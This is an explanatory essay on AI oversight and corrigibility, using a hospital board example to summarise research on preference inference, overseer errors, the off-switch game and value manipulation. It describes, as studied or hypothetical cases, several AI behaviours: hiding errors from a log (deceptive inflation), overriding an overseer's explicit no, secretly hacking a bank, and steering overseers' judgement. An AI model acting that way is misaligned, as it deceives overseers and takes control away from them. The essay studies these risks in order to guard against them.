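These figures shouldn't be taken as a limit, because language models have improved a great deal since. The hospital's AI also has years of minutes in which the board discusses its own hospital, whereas the twins had only answers to general questionnaires. But Peng and colleagues found that human experts generally couldn't predict how the twins would behave. So developers probably can't tell by intuition whether a predicted board is accurate, and will have to compare its answers with the real board's.

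### Whether the committee still has to meet

If predictions became good enough, perhaps nobody would need to ask the real board anything. This possibility came up in a discussion of Google DeepMind's work on amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise other AI systems. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) want to combine the strengths of people and AI systems when judging what an AI has done. A forum post with the same title argues that people will have to keep providing input, because an AI is unlikely to work out what they want in completely new situations without consulting them.

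One commenter disagreed. A committee that reviews an AI's proposals is a physical system, so an AI that predicts physical systems well can predict what the committee would say. If the prediction is accurate, the meeting is unnecessary. A real meeting may even be worse than a prediction, since someone can manipulate the people in the room.

Sophie Bridgers, replying for the post's authors, asked how anybody would know the prediction was accurate. People would have to provide some evidence of what they think, and do so again later, because values change and AI systems drift. A capable AI might also learn to behave differently once it knew testing was over. But she conceded that if tests showed the AI was accurate, people could contribute less. She also said the argument was mainly about training, testing and monitoring AI systems, and less about decisions in daily use.

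On that point the two sides are closer than they seemed, and Christiano's coin would give each of them much of what they want. The AI would make most decisions from its predictions, and the real committee would meet about a random few to check whether the predictions were still right. The commenter seems too optimistic about manipulation, though. The ambulance firm can't influence a predicted committee by taking it out to dinner, but an AI can try millions of proposals on it, with nobody in the room to notice anything odd.

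They disagreed more deeply about what an accurate judgement would be. Bridgers hoped to improve people's answers through deliberation, expert advice and help from AI. She imagined people answering a series of questions, and an AI using their answers to draft principles for them to criticise and revise. The commenter thought people are too inconsistent for this to work, because their conclusions depend on what they happen to have read and how someone frames the arguments. He also thought snap judgements might be an important part of being human, and not just errors to remove. He wanted the AI to learn an account of human values that holds up despite such inconsistency. That may be a better aim, but somebody still has to decide whether the AI's account is good, and it is hard to see who could do that except people.

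The board also has a reason to meet even if the AI can predict its decision accurately. A corrigible AI leaves its overseer in control, and members can't stop a decision they never hear about. They might accept this for the many small actions the AI takes each day, but they are unlikely to accept it for closing a town's emergency department.

Researchers behind the DeepMind agenda have since left the company to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit with an initial grant of $11 million. In *Sampura Research Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment*, they plan to spend the first six months building better judges, meaning any person, AI system or combination of the two that assesses an AI's behaviour. They note that most research on overseeing AI now uses language models in place of human judges, partly because this is cheaper and faster. The results therefore depend on how well the models stand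 in for people, and the digital twins give some reason to doubt that they do so well on questions of values.

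## Correcting for mistaken answers

An AI that could predict every answer the board would give would still have to decide which answers to believe. Suppose it asks a member whether the closure plan may rely on the promised but unfunded ambulance, and she says yes, although the answer she would endorse is no. She may have misread the question, or she may say yes to almost anything a polite adviser suggests. She may think the money has arrived, or she may mean her yes today and change her mind after sleeping on it.

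The right response depends on which of these has happened. If she misread the question, that is a random slip, and asking again in different words will usually expose it. If she has a habit of agreeing, that is a systematic bias, and she will say yes however often the AI asks. If she is wrong about the money, the AI should tell her the facts and ask again. If she is likely to retract her answer, the AI should wait a few days before doing anything it can't undo. But the AI gets the same yes in all four cases, so it needs a model of how she answers to tell them apart.

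### What an agreeable yes is worth

Suppose the AI thinks the odds are even that the board would endorse closing the small emergency department, and asks, "Should it close?" This invented board is agreeable. It says yes with probability 0.9 if it endorses closure and 0.6 if it doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(endorses closure | yes) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

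So a plain yes raises the probability that the board would endorse closure only from 50 to 60 percent. A naive AI might assume that a board opposed to closure would say yes only 10 percent of the time. It would use 0.1 instead of 0.6 in the formula and get a probability of 90 percent. By the earlier figures, closing is worth 10 points if the board would endorse it and −20 if it wouldn't, so the AI should close the department only if the probability is above two thirds. The naive AI would therefore close a department that the better-informed AI would keep open.

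Now the AI asks, "Should it stay open?" The board leans towards yes here too, so it says yes with probability 0.6 if it endorses closure and 0.9 if it doesn't. If the board says no, the probability that it endorses closure rises from 0.6 to 0.86. If it says yes again, and so contradicts itself, the probability returns to 0.5.

Whatever the board endorses, there is a 54 percent chance that it says yes to both questions and leaves the AI at 0.5, where it started. The naive AI would also end up at 0.5 after two yeses, because its mistakes about the two answers cancel out. Asking in both directions therefore protects an AI that doesn't know how agreeable its board is. This works only if the board leans towards yes equally strongly on both questions, and if the members don't notice that they are answering the same question twice.

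Repeating one question would be much worse. If the AI asked "Should it close?" five times and treated five yeses as independent, the probability would rise to 0.88, even though the last four probably came from the same habit as the first. But a no from an agreeable board is informative. A single no to that question would lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.2.

*Can we trust the judge?* recommends modelling human judges with signal detection theory, which measures how well a person can tell two situations apart separately from how readily they say yes. By the theory's usual measure, the agreeable board is about as discerning as one that says yes 70 percent of the time when it endorses closure and 30 percent when it doesn't. So the agreeable board isn't an especially poor judge, but its yes is weaker evidence than the other board's.

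These calculations all depend on the yes rates. To measure those rates, the AI needs some cases where it already knows what the board endorses, and it can't learn that from the board's answers alone.

### Why behaviour can't separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an AI that can already predict everything a person will do. They describe the person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. If π is her behaviour, the AI has to find a pair that satisfies

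p(R) = π.

For any set of wishes R, there is provably some planner, meaning a way of turning wishes into votes, that would make the board vote as it does. A board that votes for good hospitals may reason fairly well and want patients to live. It may also want patients to die but reason so badly that it always votes for the opposite of what it wants. Both descriptions predict the same votes, and the AI can already predict every vote, so watching the board for longer won't help. Whatever the AI then does for the board, some set of wishes that fits the evidence would make the board's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

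The natural reply is that the second description is absurdly complicated. Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that three useless explanations are among the simplest:

- The board wants nothing, and its planner produces its actual behaviour whatever it wants.
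- The board wants only to do exactly what it does at each moment, and succeeds perfectly.
- The board wants to avoid doing exactly what it does at each moment, and fails perfectly.

A program can build each of these from a record of the board's behaviour with a few extra lines. A realistic explanation also has to include the details of people's biases. For example, experiments have found that an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A sensible explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple, because a program can turn one into the other by reversing the signs of both the wishes and the planner.

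In the wording example, the AI assumed that the board says yes to closure more often when it endorses closure. The reverse assumption would be a yes rate of 0.6 for a board that endorses closure and 0.9 for one that doesn't, with the rates for the second question swapped too. Under that assumption, the AI would expect exactly the same pattern of answers, but all its conclusions about what the board endorses would be reversed.

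The proof assumes a reasonable programming language. The claim that the true explanation is more complicated than the useless ones is a conjecture, but the reversal is a serious problem even without that claim.

People do judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this means they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. These "normative assumptions" concern what counts as reasonable behaviour, and an AI needs some too. It could start by assuming that people usually choose what is better for them, and then learn how they depart from this. Researchers could also give it examples that specify what the person wants, so that it learns what her errors look like.

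An AI could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and believe, from her cards, that she will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and believe from his confident manner that his hand is even better. If she decided by calculating the odds from her cards, she wanted the money. The hospital's AI could similarly check the minutes to see whether members discussed journey times or merely agreed with the chair. It would have to assume that the recorded reasons were the real ones.

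Preferring a person's revised answer to their original one is also a normative assumption. In a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, some people changed their minds about which of two answers was rational after hearing an argument for one of them. An AI can therefore get a person to retract an answer by arguing against it, and the retraction is better evidence than the original answer only if the argument didn't corrupt the person's judgement.

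The theorem is less troubling in practice than it sounds, because nobody seriously thinks that the board wants patients to die and keeps failing to bring that about. But people have to supply the assumption that rules this out, and they agree much less about harder cases, such as whether a member who recoils from comparing deaths in the hills with deaths in the city is showing a bias or expressing a value.

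### When the overseer hasn't seen what happened

An answer can also be wrong because the overseer has a false picture of what the AI did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the AI on what she believes it did. Training then favours whatever looks best to her. The usual theory of training on human feedback assumes instead that the person sees everything that matters.

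In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI has to install two pieces of software, and the person judging it sees only a log. If the second installation fails, the log shows an error message, but the AI can add an instruction that hides any errors. When the log shows nothing about the second installation, she can't tell whether the AI skipped it or hid a failure. If she isn't suspicious enough, the AI learns in training to hide errors. The researchers call this deceptive inflation, because the AI gets a better rating by making her overestimate its work.

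They also describe the opposite failure, overjustification, in which the AI does worse work to avoid being underrated. For example, a doctoral student might spend a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he has worked, and leave no time to discuss what to do next. If the same events always produce the same log, and the behaviour that looks best isn't the behaviour that is best, then training leads to at least one of these two failures.

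Suppose the board values a month with an ambulance in the hills at 10 points and a month without one at −10. The arrangement falls through, and the AI's monthly report doesn't mention the ambulance. The board thinks there is an 80 percent chance that no news means the ambulance is running, so it rates the month at

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6.

An AI that treats this rating as a judgement of what really happened concludes that a cancelled ambulance and a silent report are worth 6 points. An AI that models the board's belief learns only that 0.8x + 0.2y = 6, where x is the value of a month with the ambulance and y the value of a month without it. The true values fit this equation, but so do x = 5 and y = 10, which would mean the board prefers no ambulance.

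A second report can determine both x and y. If the AI openly reports a cancellation and the board rates that month at −10, then y is −10 and x must be 10. The AI's model of the board's belief doesn't have to be perfect. If it had put the belief at 75 percent instead of 80, it would have calculated x as 11.3, which is close enough here.

Lang and colleagues prove general versions of both results. Even with unlimited feedback and a perfect model of the person's beliefs, the AI can be left unsure what she wants, and acting on some of the remaining possibilities may be worse than taking her ratings at face value. Without this ambiguity, small errors in the model cause only small errors in the values the AI infers.

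They also tried both methods on four cases with a simulated person. Ordinary training didn't find the best behaviour in any of them. Training that accounted for the person's beliefs found it in three, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. The cases were tiny, and the program was given the simulated person's exact beliefs.

No real person holds a probability for every possible course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore assume that people think about a few features of what an AI has done, such as whether a piece of computer code is valid or has a security flaw. The person's rating is then

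Σ (how strongly she believes a feature is present) × (how much she likes it),

where the sum is over the features. Once the AI has worked out how much she likes each feature, it can judge its own work by the features that are really there. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. It sometimes only hovered in front of the ball, and people watching a video thought it had succeeded and rated it well. An AI that knew they had made this mistake would conclude that they liked grasping, not hovering.

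Such a method needs some ratings of flaws that the reviewer notices, as Lang and Forré's example about code shows. A reviewer rates four pieces of code, one of which has a security flaw that she misses. Because she never knowingly rates a flaw, her ratings don't show whether she likes or dislikes flaws, and the AI might conclude that it should add more. If she also rates one piece whose flaw she notices, the AI can work out her views correctly, even though she still misses the other flaw.

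The AI has to know which flaws the overseer noticed, but nobody can list every feature a real person considers. Lang and Forré show that a broader model is enough, as long as it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from large AI models, whose internal representations may already contain the concepts people use. This proposal has not yet been tested in experiments.

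The method also carries a danger, because an AI that knows what the board fails to notice knows what it could do undetected. Where possible, the AI should tell the board what it has missed instead of silently adjusting for the mistake. For example, it should give a member answering the question about full beds today's figure rather than reinterpret her answer.

### Overseers who agree with the machine

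Giving people the facts, or time to find them, may not be enough if they already expect the AI to be right. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that AI systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways, so an overseer who trusts an AI because of its past successes may trust it on tasks where it fails.

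Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested how well people can check an AI's answers when they know it is usually right. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. For each question, participants went through these steps:

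1. They said how likely they thought each answer was.
2. They read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the participants also got a list of things to look into, written by the same model.
3. They revised their estimate.
4. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

The participants who got GPT-4's research suggestions were right 73 percent of the time and the others 74 percent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time, so somebody who accepted every answer would have done slightly better than either group.

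More worryingly, when GPT-4 was wrong, participants were on average more confident in its answer after trying to check it than before. Checking was still of some use, since they moved further towards its correct answers than towards its wrong ones. But many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One participant wrote that the AI must be correct because they had found nothing that specifically disputed its answer. The suggestions may not have helped, since experts thought only 39 percent of those given for the wrong answers were likely to point a non-expert in the right direction.

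An earlier experiment by the same researchers had a similar result. In it, 192 people each answered four hard questions and could talk to GPT-3.5, an older model. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, and people who talked to it were right 69 percent of the time. Those who also read its arguments for both answers reached 73 percent, which wasn't significantly different from the model alone.

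Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On the factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model on average. The researchers suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works well while the model is usually right, but it doesn't detect the model's mistakes.

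All of these models are old, and the participants weren't experts. Recchia and colleagues say their results tell us little about more elaborate methods such as debate. Board members also know their own hospital much better than the freelancers knew surgery. But the study shows how an AI can misread agreement. If a board member accepts whatever the AI recommends, an AI that treats her approval as a second opinion is in effect counting its own opinion twice.

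### Errors in unknown places

The AI can ask again to remove random slips, and it can allow for biases it knows about. Systematic errors that nobody has located are harder to correct, and splitting a decision into easier questions doesn't remove them if people sometimes get those wrong too. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers how to handle them.

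The proposal assumes that the person is wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which. It changes the rules of debate between Alice, the AI defending a claim, and Bob, the AI attacking it. Bob may replace some of the person's answers with whatever he likes, as long as his rule for choosing them applies to no more than a fraction ε of questions. In theory, with unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size.

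If Alice's case for closing the department depends on one answer about the ambulance, Bob can replace that answer and win. If fifty separate answers support her case and it needs only thirty of them, Bob may not be able to replace enough. Relying on more answers than the case needs is a good way to guard against errors that nobody can find, because the AI doesn't need to know where they are.

It is difficult to decide which questions the fraction should apply to. Suppose the board would be wrong about 100 of the 10,000 questions it might ordinarily face, or 1 percent. A debate might ask it only twenty questions, and all twenty could be among those 100. Skilled debaters may well end up asking unusual questions that people answer badly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a similar danger in AI research done by AI. Training removes the mistakes that human reviewers catch,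 so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

UK AISI could instead measure the fraction of wrong answers over the questions that trained debaters ask, which researchers can observe. But they would still have to assume that people are rarely wrong about those questions. One commenter asked how to check this without knowing the right answers. The author replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes give better answers to compare with. Otherwise, researchers could raise ε until the method stops being useful, then reduce it slightly. The author conceded that this "isn't amazing", and it bases the safety margin on the method's usefulness rather than on how often people are wrong.

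### Overruling a plain no

An AI that understands that people make mistakes has a reason to ignore their answers. Suppose the hospital's AI is again 95 percent sure that the board would endorse closing the department, and thinks the board's answers are right 80 percent of the time. If the board says no, the probability falls only to 83 percent, and closing is still worth 4.8 points on average. So the AI closes the department against the board's express instruction, calculating that this serves the board.

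Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a machine would let a person stop it. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the human, and being off is worth 0. The robot wants what is best for the human but isn't sure what U is. If π(U) is the probability that the human lets it go ahead, the robot's incentive to wait for her decision is

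E[ π(U) × U ] − max( E[U], 0 ).

If the human always makes the right choice, the robot's incentive to defer to her is never negative, and it is positive as long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. She would use the off switch only when the action was bad for her, so the incentive is the value of the information her choice provides.

The result changes if the human makes mistakes. An AI that is 95 percent sure gains by waiting only if the board is right more than 90.5 percent of the time, and one that is 99 percent sure needs the board to be right more than 98 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the robot is certain of what the human wants, waiting is best only if the human never makes a mistake. They think deferring would sometimes be wrong, and give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer him an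 off switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a trade-off in how uncertain a robot should be about what an irrational person wants. A robot that is too sure has less reason to let her switch it off, while one that is too unsure keeps asking and isn't much use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the person as sending the robot a message and finds that she has no incentive to lie. So she can lose control of the robot even when she is honest, if it thinks she is mistaken.

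Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. In their model, the robot can even gain by changing her so that she perfectly pursues whatever it thinks she wants. They add that the model doesn't yet include ideas such as self-determination, which most people would object to losing.

Yudkowsky calls a more general form of this objection the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that defers only because it has something to learn will stop deferring once it has learned everything it can from the person. It may still be unsure what she wants, but if her answers can't reduce that uncertainty, it has no reason to wait for them. It will do whatever seems best on average, and treat her attempts to stop it as behaviour it has already taken into account.

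One reply, that this is fine if the AI has really learned what she wants, is weak because an AI with a false model of her can be just as confident as one with a true model. The off switch is there for the case where the model is false. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the better point that the person may know something about the world that the AI doesn't. Even an AI that understood the board's values perfectly would benefit from stopping if a member had just heard that the road to the hill villages had collapsed. But this gives the AI a reason to wait only while it believes the board may know such things.

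Developers could also try to keep the AI unsure of the person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone can't determine what a person wants, but this kind of uncertainty doesn't help, because no further answer can remove it and so the AI has no reason to ask.

Approval-direction is a more promising reply. The AI would consider how the board would rate being overruled, as well as how it would rate the closure. Almost any board would rate being overruled very badly, which is as easy to predict as people's dislike of being misled. But the AI could still reason that the board's objection to being overruled was another mistake. Developers would therefore have to stop the AI from correcting for mistakes when it predicts how the board would react to losing control.

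This suggests a rule that the AI may use its model of the board's errors to doubt a yes, to ask again or to explain something, but never to act against a no. If the AI's 95 percent confidence is justified and the board is right 80 percent of the time, waiting for the board's decision is worth 7.4 points and closing straight away is worth 8.5, so the rule loses 1.1 points. But if the AI should have been only 60 percent sure, waiting is worth 3.2 points and closing straight away loses 2, so the rule gains 5.2. The rule is worth having if the chance that the AI is this overconfident is above about 17 percent. The developers have to do this calculation, because an AI that had these doubts about itself wouldn't be 95 percent sure.

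The rule also has to define a no as the answer that blocks the action, whether the board says "yes" or "no". If the AI asks the agreeable board "Should it close?", a board that opposes closure will say yes 60 percent of the time, and the department will close. If the AI asks "Should it stay open?" and closes the department only on a no, a board that opposes closure will see it close only 10 percent of the time. The second question also blocks more closures that the board would have endorsed. Even so, if the AI is 60 percent sure to begin with, the second question is worth 1.6 points and the first only 0.6, because a wrong closure does much more harm than a missed one.

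## Good intentions without the skill to ask well

An AI that never does what the board has refused can still do harm by asking the wrong question, or by failing to notice that there was something to ask, even while sincerely trying to serve the board. Whether this is a failure of alignment depends on how alignment is defined.

In 2018 Christiano proposed a narrow meaning of alignment, which researchers now usually call intent alignment. An AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants. Its competence is how well it does what it is trying to do. Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as he can to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or not know that his employer would mind it. He may even build an AI that works against her while trying to build one that helps. More knowledge would make him a better assistant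 without making him more aligned.

Suppose an assistant buys his overseer apples because he thinks she likes them, when she actually prefers oranges. He is still aligned, because he is trying to get her what she wants and is only wrong about what that is. He can also be aligned and make a mistake about whether to ask her. He should consider how much the fruit matters to her, how sure he is, and how annoying the question would be, and he can misjudge any of these.

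Christiano concedes that the definition is very imprecise. It is hard to say what a machine is "trying" to do, and knowing the objective its developers trained it on isn't enough to tell. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but most people aren't trying to have as many as possible.

An aligned AI also needn't be corrigible. An AI with a good description of someone's long-term values might take control away from her for a while because that was the quickest way to serve those values. Christiano's intuition is that every corrigible AI is aligned, but not the other way round.

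### Two honest mistakes

Suppose the hospital's AI is aligned in Christiano's sense and makes two mistakes. When the chair writes, "Let's look at this again in the spring," she means no, but the AI takes her literally and puts a new closure plan on the April agenda. She objects, and the AI withdraws the plan.

The other mistake happens more slowly. The board members are busy, so the AI writes its monthly reports in regional averages, which are easy to read. It asks whether the reports are clear, and the members say yes. After a year, they judge every plan by what it does for the average patient and no longer ask about the 3,000 people in the hill villages. At the start, they would have been dismayed to learn that this would happen. The AI has corrupted the board's judgement, although every report was true and the AI had nothing to gain.

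In a more dramatic example from the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai asks his AI to make some money, and it secretly hacks into his bank because it doesn't know he would think this wrong. Christiano called this a failure of competence. He said it would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI kept the hack secret because it knew Dai would stop it. He expected a competent AI to avoid the mistake easily, and thought that even an AI that made it would remain open to correction.

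Another participant thought the AI's attitude was also at fault, since it had made a rough guess about Dai's morals and pursued it too hard, without asking him anything. This is fair, because an AI doesn't have to know much about banks or morals to know that acting on a rough guess is risky. Part of the skill of asking is taking one's own ignorance seriously, and it is hard to say whether that is a matter of motive or competence.

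### The skills the AI needs before it can ask

To ask the board safely, the AI has to predict how a question will affect the members, notice when a sentence could mean two things, and judge when an answer is worth the risk of distorting the board's views. It would learn most of this by asking people, so it would have to start asking before it had the skills to do so safely.

This is Dai's original dilemma, applied to the skill of being helpful. People can't explain this skill, so an AI could learn it only by giving them whole problems with their full context, and that much material might corrupt them. Small questions are safer, but people don't use the skill to answer them.

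An AI with a shallow understanding of language also can't tell when it needs to ask. A reader who knows only one meaning of a phrase often doesn't notice that it's ambiguous, so the AI that misread the chair's letter had no reason to check.

Another participant described a trade-off between two kinds of corrigibility: not trying to bring about bad outcomes, and being good at producing outcomes that leave people in control. If the copies of the overseer see a lot of information, the group may be skilled but have bad aims, whereas if they see very little, its aims may be sound but it will be clumsy. He didn't know whether any amount in between would give enough of both.

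The AI could learn from existing texts and recordings instead, which partly solves the problem because reading what people have written doesn't change their judgement. Language models learn a lot about people this way before they advise anybody. But as the digital twins showed, knowing about people in general isn't enough to know this board, and the AI can't learn from old minutes how members would react to a question they have never been asked. Questioning outsiders would only bring back the same dilemma. Dai added that if the AI gets its skills from outside, it isn't clear what splitting tasks into tiny pieces has contributed.

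He concluded that until an AI has these skills, it is either not much use, because it refuses every task that requires understanding somebody, or dangerous, because it accepts such tasks and makes mistakes like the one with the bank. He also suspected that an AI starting with a "brain" so unlike ours would need superhuman speed or intelligence to model people as well as we do. If so, an AI of human ability wouldn't be safe yet.

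Christiano didn't accept this. He argued that understanding the user is only one of many things that affect how dangerous an assistant is, and he saw no clear reason why a human-level AI should be worse at it than a person. He thought an AI's ability to understand users would depend mostly on its capacity and on how much practice it got at predicting people. Language models offer some support for his view, since they learn by predicting text that people have written.

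### Starting with a small core

In Christiano's plan, the AI doesn't need all these skills at the start. He hoped to find or train a small core of reasoning that many copies could use together. As the group grew, it should never start looking for ways around the overseer, and it should get better at modelling her, noticing ambiguity, and weighing the value of an answer against the risk of changing her values. He wasn't optimistic about finding a core that was already good at these things, and he agreed that a small one couldn't reliably detect ambiguity.

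The core would depend partly on how the copies word their questions to one another. Christiano had warned that a copy should ask what to do given that a list is its best guess about the user's values, rather than which behaviour is best according to the list. A copy that remembers the list is a guess has a reason to check it by asking further questions, which it wouldn't have if it treated the list as fixed.

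Likewise, a copy shouldn't ask only for the fastest way to make the user toast. It should ask about the drawbacks at the same time, so that no other copy designs a method without considering whether she would object. If a copy working backwards from a goal reaches the step of making sure that "this meddlesome human" can't interfere, it should recognise that the step is bad.

Even the people discussing this had trouble understanding one another. Dai and another participant both misread Christiano's example of the two questions, and Dai guessed that more than 80 percent of readers had probably been confused too. He had read the example carefully and had no motive to misread it, but he discovered his mistake only because he could ask Christiano what he meant.

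A growing core would probably cope with the chair's letter. A larger group of copies could use her complaint to guide a search of her correspondence, and find that she has never returned to anything she put off until the spring. A more skilful AI might also notice that the board no longer asks about the villages. But it would have to notice this before the members' judgement changed, or else know that their earlier concern was worth preserving. The plan doesn't ensure that the AI will gain this skill before the damage is done.

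Dai worried that an AI might be worse than people at learning values in its early years, whatever it could do later. Christiano accepted that his approach might produce a world where moral progress lags behind other progress, or where dangerous misunderstandings are more common. He wanted an AI that could at least "sit down with us and have a coherent conversation about this risk".

### Consulting the board as an action it can approve

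Asking a question is an action, so an approval-directed AI can evaluate it like any other. It predicts how the board would rate being consulted and compares this with how the board would rate each thing it could do without asking. It can predict that the board wants to make the decision about the emergency department itself, even without knowing what the board would decide.

Christiano thought an AI could usually recognise such cases from simple arguments about what is irreversible and what uses up resources. Anyone can see that a permanently binding agreement is serious, even if it takes extraordinary sophistication to tell which agreements are good. He suspected his critics were imagining an AI that was very smart in some ways and "implausibly dumb in others".

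One of these critics proposed a stricter test. Whenever the overseer would consider an action high-impact, the AI should recognise this with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is small. Suppose ε is 1 percent and the AI takes 1,000 actions a day, one of them high-impact. It may then miss three or four of the 365 high-impact actions it faces each year, possibly including the closure.

The critic doubted that an AI could pass this test in unfamiliar situations unless it saw the world much as its overseer does. He compared the AI to a new chief executive who has more business experience than the company's founder but none of her taste. Such an executive can ruin the company because he doesn't know which changes matter. Christiano replied that seeing the world as the overseer does is one way to generalise well, but not the only one.

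Dai raised the more basic difficulty that whether an action is reversible depends on what you value. A patient in the city may die for every month without a heart team at night, and nobody can undo that, so keeping the department open may be irreversible too, even though it looks cautious. Avoiding irreversible actions works if the AI is only slightly unsure what the board values, because it can avoid whatever would be irreversible on any plausible view. If it has very little idea what the board values, almost anything it does might be irreversible and important.

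Christiano's simple arguments seem to be enough for the closure. The AI can tell that the staff will leave and be hard to win back, and that the board would want to be asked first. The arguments don't help with the chair's letter, because the AI sees only one meaning in it and has nothing to ask about, but that mistake leads to nothing worse than an awkward item on the board's agenda.

The reports are a much harder case. A monthly report doesn't look irreversible, so nothing prompts the AI to treat it as a serious decision. The AI did consult the board about its reports, and the board approved. By the end of the year, the board would also approve of hearing so little about the villages. The AI can't find this damage by consulting the board, however often it does so, because the damage is to the judgement the board uses to approve things.

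### A roughly right start

Christiano's most ambitious reply is that mistakes of this kind tend to correct themselves. In *Corrigibility* he describes a "broad basin of attraction", meaning a wide range of starting points that all lead to an acceptable result. He argues that an AI with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants can still tell that she would want that idea improved, so it will help her improve it. If the AI designs a successor, it will try to make one that shares her preferences rather than its own distorted version of them.

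He imagines AI development as a walk along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep leads back to the path. The more common picture is a walk along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal. He admits that the ravine is a simplification and that some small changes could still throw the AI out of it.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, explains that an assistant that is extremely careful about whether it is really helping will want to learn more ways it might go wrong, which makes it more careful still. The FAQ also considers a chain of a hundred delegations from one assistant to the next. The original instruction would normally become badly distorted, but each assistant can check back whenever it is unsure. Christiano agreed that corrigibility might not be safely learnable, or might not correct itself, and said he would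 then be far more pessimistic about his whole plan.

A commenter compared the basin to a space probe that engineers can reprogram by radio. They can repair almost any software fault while the probe still receives their messages, but if they accidentally send instructions that stop it receiving, no later message will help. After misreading the chair's letter, the AI still accepts correction, and the chair tells it what went wrong. In the case of the monthly reports, the AI would still accept correction, but its overseers no longer know that anything is wrong.

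Suppose the board has a 50 percent chance each month of noticing a mistake, and the AI always fixes what the board notices. The chance that a mistake lasts six months is then 1.6 percent. Now suppose the mistake also dulls the board's attention, so that the chance of noticing it halves with every month it goes unnoticed, from 50 percent to 25, then 12.5. The chance that it lasts six months rises to 29 percent, even though the AI is just as willing to be corrected. Waiting longer hardly helps, because the chance that the board never notices is also about 29 percent.

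### Which overseer the AI answers to

Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, imagines a valet helping an ageing billionaire write his will. The billionaire wants to look through the family albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews, but there are too many photographs for him to see them all. The valet could decide the outcome by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. Choosing a representative selection would clearly be better.

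The case is harder if the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could emphasise administrative costs, animals, or people close to home. Any of these would fit the billionaire's vague current views and shape what he cares about afterwards. Armstrong thinks forbidding a list of manipulative techniques is pointless if an AI can lead people to the same conclusions through an hour's pleasant conversation. He concludes that strong corrigibility requires the AI to work out what people really value, and that once it has done this, corrigibility adds little.

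Christiano answered that what the AI is trying to do matters more than how pleasant the conversation is. The user can ask the AI what it hopes to achieve. If it says it wants him to believe some claim, he can tell it to stop influencing him in ways he doesn't currently endorse, and a corrigible AI will stop. If it lies, he can ask related questions until he notices an inconsistency. To avoid discovery, the AI would have to tell an elaborate set of lies, which a well-meaning AI doesn't do by accident. Armstrong replied that truthful answers can mislead as well. The valet could say he was trying to help the billionaire write his will as well as possible, which "wouldn't even be a lie".

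Dai's example is harder to answer because it involves no deception. An AI openly suggests discussing whether its user ought to value X, and offers to present the most important arguments on both sides. But it overrates certain kinds of moral argument, and its efforts to make the arguments easy to understand also make them very convincing. It answers every question honestly, but the user ends up believing something false. Nothing then pushes the AI back towards the user's original view.

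So Dai asked whether the AI should be corrigible to the user as he was before the conversation or as he is now. Christiano said it had to be the current user, because the basin exists only in that case. Dai pointed out that the AI can then move the basin. In the hospital, the AI would faithfully serve a board that its own reports had changed.

Christiano accepted that this can happen. He aimed for people's values to change in the ways they want, so that they end up no worse off than if they had reflected without the AI. He also suggested that changes in work, schooling, family life and religion over the last few centuries may have done more than AI will to change people's values without their endorsement. The FAQ concedes that an assistant that thinks only in ways you approve of might accidentally persuade you to become a suicide bomber, and calls this a potentially severe problem. But it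 says a very capable human assistant could do the same, and that Christiano's plan isn't meant to prevent it.

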